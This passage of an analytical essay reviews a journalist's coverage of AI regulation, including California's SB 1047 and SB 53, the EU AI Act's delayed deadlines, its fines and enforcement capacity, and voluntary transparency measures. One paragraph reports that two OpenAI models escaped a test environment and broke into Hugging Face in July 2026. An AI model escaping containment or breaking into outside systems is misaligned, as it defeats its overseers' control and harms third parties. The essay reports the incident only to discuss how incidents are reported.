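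Opponents of the bill included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. They called its language vague and said developers might be liable for what customers did with a modified model. They also warned that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source projects and help China. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, liked the aim of making developers accountable but pointed out that research coalitions and philanthropic organisations train large models too.

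The $100 million threshold would have spared nearly all start-ups the direct costs. But a start-up that builds on a free model from Meta would still have lost out if Meta had stopped releasing its models for fear of being sued. Wiener replied that the state could sue a developer only if it had failed to test a model or reduce its risks and a catastrophe had then occurred. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the companies that remained opposed.

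Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, as Fortune (2024) reported, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The objections are consistent if size is a poor guide to risk, but the most capable models of the time were also the biggest, and a company needs a threshold it can check in advance. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* called the point about smaller models "particularly puzzling", because there had been no reports of Newsom raising it during months of amendments. Newsom asked a group of experts including Li to help develop better guardrails. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) noted that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days.

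### What Lazzaro wrote about it

Lazzaro reported very little about US federal action or state bills. Her issue of 4 January 2024 has a news brief, based on an Associated Press story, about California bills expected to deal with AI-generated cyberattacks and bioweapons, among other things. Those bills probably included the plan that became SB 1047.

She covers SB 1047 mainly in three paragraphs of her 19 September 2024 essay. She calls it "the most significant bill of them all", says that it has split the AI community, and explains that it will become law if Newsom does nothing by 30 September. She doesn't mention the $100 million threshold or what developers would have to do. She quotes no supporters, only Newsom, who worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". She doesn't comment on his warning, though she had devoted an essay to attacking warnings of this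 kind a year earlier.

A week later, in *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI's rapid progress* (2024), she wrote that "some lawmakers" were using a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to decide which rules should apply to it. If she meant SB 1047, she had the wrong measure, because the bill used training cost and computing power. In the next paragraph she described Molmo, a family of small models whose makers said it could match OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Molmo was a good example of the problem Newsom would raise in his veto three days later, but she didn't connect it to the bill.

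None of her lead headlines in Fortune's listings from 30 May to 12 September 2024 mentions SB 1047, though a news brief may have covered it. She took no position on the bill in either September issue, so citing her as a supporter or an opponent would be wrong. Goldman's coverage is a better source for the arguments about the bill.

### Did the states get there first?

States have done far more than Congress to regulate AI, if regulating means placing duties on AI companies. Colorado passed a broad law on AI and discrimination in May 2024, but later delayed its start date. After the SB 1047 veto, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that no bill of similar scope had made it out of any committee in Congress.

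Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025) describes California as the first state to enact a major AI safety law, in a year when the firm was tracking 1,093 AI bills nationwide. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It is milder than SB 1047 and relies much more on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued for national rules over a "patchwork" of state ones. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

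Lazzaro had made a similar complaint to Lehane's. In September 2024 she wrote that state laws continued a "fractured approach" that made life harder for users and companies, and she hoped California's would push Congress to "finally stop dragging its feet". Many people in Washington who shared this complaint wanted to remove the state laws first. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so those in California and New York remained law.

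Congress has acted on one narrow subject, intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The federal review of the most powerful models, introduced in June 2026, is voluntary. Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

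## What does she say about the EU AI Act, and about whether rules are enforced?

The European Union passed a general law on AI while Congress was still discussing one. Lazzaro called the vote "a giant leap for AI regulation" but spent much of her essay doubting that the EU could enforce the law. She was right to worry about the slow deadlines and about uneven enforcement across the member states. Her argument about fines is weaker, and one of her later essays partly contradicts it.

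### What the Act requires

Lazzaro reported the deal on the Act in a news brief on 12 December 2023, in the issue that opened with *Multimodal AI puts on quite a show* (2023). The brief's heading, "The EU officially enacts the EU AI Act", was wrong because negotiators had only reached a political agreement, as her colleague David Meyer wrote the day before in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (2023). Parliament passed the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, national ministers approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August. All the Act's deadlines run from that last date, so a company that relied on the heading would have calculated them almost eight months too early.

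Her main essay on the law, *The EU AI Act passed. Now the real work begins* (2024), reuses much of the brief. She lists uses of AI that the Act bans outright: untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, systems that use biometric data to categorise people by sensitive characteristics, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Police may still use biometric identification, within limits.

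A second group of uses is legal but "high-risk". Her examples include critical infrastructure, education, employment, health care, banking and border management. Companies that supply these systems have to manage the risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system.

Lazzaro's description of the Act's rules for general-purpose AI is misleading. She writes that its requirements for general-purpose systems apply "particularly for applications it deems high risk", but the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk applications. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk without containing a large language model. The developer of a large model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, whatever customers use the model for. Developers of the most powerful models also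 have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

### Deadlines that moved

Lazzaro expected the EU AI Act's bans to apply after six months, its rules for general-purpose AI after a year, and most of the rest after two to three years. She called this "a lot of time in the world of AI" and thought the EU might face "a whole new landscape" by then.

The wait has since become longer. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, that European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in July 2025 there would be no pause. By November the Commission was expected to propose a delay. The resulting simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

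| Rules | Original start | Start after the package |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act | 2 Feb 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI | 2 Aug 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 Aug 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 Dec 2026 |
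| Standalone high-risk systems | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 |

There is a reasonable case for the delay. The Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. A company that has to show its hiring software is accurate needs to know how regulators will measure accuracy. Lazzaro considers only the drawbacks of waiting, but they matter too. People whom an algorithm screens for a job or a loan will get the Act's protection 16 months later than planned.

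An incident in July 2026 supports her worry better than anything in her essay. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. For almost a year, developers of the most powerful models had been required to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not enforce that requirement until days later.

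### Who enforces it?

The Commission's AI Office now supervises general-purpose AI for the whole EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also seek fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people just before these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

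The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Nobody appears to have been fined under the Act by early December 2026, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. The first large fine under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, was €50 million against Google, eight months after that law took effect. The AI Office has also said it prefers informal talks with developers and will use its formal powers where talks fail, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

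National authorities are responsible for enforcing most of the other rules, and Lazzaro was right to expect problems with consistency across 27 member states. Governments were supposed to have their authorities in place by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Poland's parliament was still working on a bill to create its regulator shortly before the August 2026 deadline. National enforcement powers formally took effect that month, but a country with no authority can't use them. An employer who illegally uses emotion recognition could therefore be investigated in one country but not in another.

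This matters much less for companies such as OpenAI and Google in their role as model developers, because they answer to a single body, the AI Office in Brussels. The simplification package gave that office a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lazzaro mentions the office, which was still planned when she wrote, but doesn't explain this difference. She also quotes Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who said that high-risk algorithms would be "impossible to regulate". Nobody can test that prediction properly until the high-risk rules apply.

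Her other doubt was about funding for civil society. She cites a report in which the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that industry lobbying and corporate philanthropy were squeezing out groups that speak for the public, and that these groups must be "resourced effectively". The Center is an advocacy group, and it wrote the report for the European AI & Society Fund, which gives grants to such groups. Lazzaro names the fund but doesn't point out their interest in the report's conclusion.

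The groups could still be right that they need more money, because preparing a good complaint against a large developer takes technical staff, who have to be paid. They do now have some formal channels for raising concerns. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach within its remit, insiders have a whistleblower tool, and one of the two chairs of the Act's advisory forum comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group.

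### Are fines just a cost of doing business?

Lazzaro gave the range of fines as "between" $8.2 million and $38.2 million, or 1.5% to 7% of global turnover if that was higher. She probably took these figures from summaries of the December deal, since the consultancy Edelman Global Advisory gave the same percentages at the time. The final text has three levels:

- up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices
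- up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information.

So the lowest percentage is 1%, not 1.5%. Her word "between" is a bigger problem because it suggests a minimum fine, and there isn't one. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* calls the amounts "ceilings, not price tags". The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones.

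She then argued that EU fines on tech giants had often been "little more than a slap on the wrist" or a cost of doing business. Her example was Meta, which the EU fined $1.3 billion in 2023 for privacy violations. Meta's year-end results still sent its shares up 20%.

Meta had revenue of $134.9 billion and profit of $39.1 billion in 2023, so the fine was just under 1% of revenue, or about three and a half days of sales. On the same revenue, the AI Act's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of about $4 billion. The 7% ceiling would allow about $9.4 billion, almost a quarter of the year's profit, which very few companies would treat as a routine expense.

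But the GDPR also allows large fines, up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. For Meta that was about $4.7 billion, and regulators fined it little more than a quarter of that. Ireland's regulator, which leads on Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin, didn't want to fine it at all in this case, but other European regulators overruled it. Their disagreement is better evidence for Lazzaro's doubt that rules are enforced evenly than anything she cites, but she describes the fine simply as the EU's.

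The share price is poor evidence because the jump came in February 2024, more than eight months after the fine, when Meta reported strong sales and announced its first dividend. Investors could have thought the fine was painful and still bought the shares.

A better test is whether a company would profit from breaking the rule. Suppose a company with Meta's revenue expects to gain $2 billion from a breach and has a one in four chance of getting the maximum fine. Its expected fine is about $1 billion if fines are capped at 3% of revenue, so the breach is profitable, but a 7% cap raises the expected fine to about $2.4 billion, more than the gain. If the chance of a fine falls to one in ten, the breach is profitable under either cap. The number of evaluators at the AI Office, currently 36, may therefore matter as much as the Act's caps on fines.

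Meta's conduct after the fine gives Lazzaro some support. Regulators had also ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed against the fine, and it never had to stop the transfers because a new EU-US agreement made them legal again before the deadline.

However, her essay of 12 September 2024, *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it*, describes the same privacy law changing what Meta did. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, told an Australian inquiry that the company had trained AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. Unlike Australians, Europeans could opt out, which Claybaugh said was a result of Europe's "existing regulatory landscape". Meta had also paused the launch of its AI products in Europe.

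Lazzaro concluded that Meta would put privacy first only if regulators forced it to. That's a fair reading of the testimony, but it's hard to reconcile with her view that EU penalties hardly matter to tech giants. Meta changed its plans without a new fine, because it was unsure what the GDPR allowed. An order to keep a product off the market can cost more than a fine, and the AI Office can now issue such orders. The effect on Meta was limited, though, since it began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, with a form for people who objected.

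In the same essay, she responded to the argument that regulation helps big companies. She wrote that these companies already dominate, partly because they have so much user data, and that privacy rules might give smaller rivals "a fighting chance". This is plausible for AI training data, but the research on websites' suppliers after the GDPR found that small suppliers lost out, at least at first.

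### Enforcing the laws that already exist

Two weeks after the AI Act essay, Lazzaro wrote that there were "so many AI regulatory bodies popping up", citing a UN advisory body, a Council of Europe committee, the EU's new AI Office and a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute. She concluded that carrying out the rules matters most. That is sound, but most of these groups had no rules to carry out. Only the AI Office was going to regulate anyone. The UN body wrote recommendations, the Council of Europe committee was drafting a treaty, and the US consortium helped the government develop guidelines.

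In the essay, Ravit Dotan argues for enforcing existing law. She told Lazzaro that calls for new laws can "distract the public's attention" from the laws companies already have to obey. If she is right, executives who ask for new AI rules may be avoiding laws that already apply to them.

One of her examples was the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in December 2023 that Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores and wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security for five years. The FTC relied on its long-standing power to act against unfair business practices and didn't need an AI law.

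The case also shows the limits of the approach. Rite Aid used the system from 2012 to 2020, and the settlement came more than three years after it stopped using it. That is faster than waiting for Congress, but it came too late to help the people whom staff had followed or searched. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It can investigate a developer, as it was doing with OpenAI, Dotan's other example, but it has no general power to make every developer test a model before release or report a dangerous failure, which would require a new law.

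The effect of existing law also depends on who enforces it. In December 2025, under President Trump, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. Dotan's approach therefore has some of the weakness of Biden's executive order, since a new administration can drop it without repealing anything.

### Measures nobody has to follow

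Lazzaro was consistently sceptical of voluntary measures. On 24 October 2023, in *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*, she reported on a Stanford University index that scored ten developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 37. Meta scored highest, with 54, while OpenAI got 48, Anthropic 36 and Amazon 12. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, told her that companies disclosed "almost nothing" about labour practices or the effects of their models. Lazzaro's explanation was that "there aren't any requirements to be transparent, so why would they be?"

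The later scores only partly support her. The average rose to 58 in 2024, before any of the EU's duties for these models applied, so publicity and pressure from researchers may have helped. It then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the institute behind the index. The researchers had changed the indicators and added four companies, so the two averages are hard to compare, but Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is large. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average in 2025. The code may have made them more open, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it.

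In *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (June 2024), Lazzaro wrote about red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had described several methods. Experts can examine one danger in depth, but this is slow and hard to scale. An AI model can attack another model quickly and across many risks. Members of the public find a wide range of problems but rarely investigate them deeply. Two companies can therefore both say they have red-teamed a model after doing very different tests. Lazzaro was right that a law requiring test results needs a standard for the tests.

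However, she was wrong to say there was "no indication" of when the US government's standards would arrive. Biden's order had set a deadline of 270 days, which fell on 26 July 2024. That day, six weeks after her article, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on testing the most powerful models. The guidance was voluntary, so it met only part of the need she described.

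Her last essay on voluntary measures was *Bias in medical algorithms is one of AI's long-running issues* (December 2024). It covers 29 recommendations from an international group, 18 for people who compile medical datasets and 11 for people who use them. Lazzaro explains the problem well with an algorithm that many US hospitals used to decide who needed extra care. It measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it rated those patients as healthier than they were. Under the recommendations, developers would report which groups a dataset leaves out and test how well a system works for each group.

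Lazzaro wrote that only regulation could ensure anyone applied these lessons. She overlooked a US rule from May 2024 that required most health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use to make decisions about patients. The rule was based on the Affordable Care Act of 2010, so it was close to what Dotan had recommended. The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. But for AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices, that duty now starts in August 2028.
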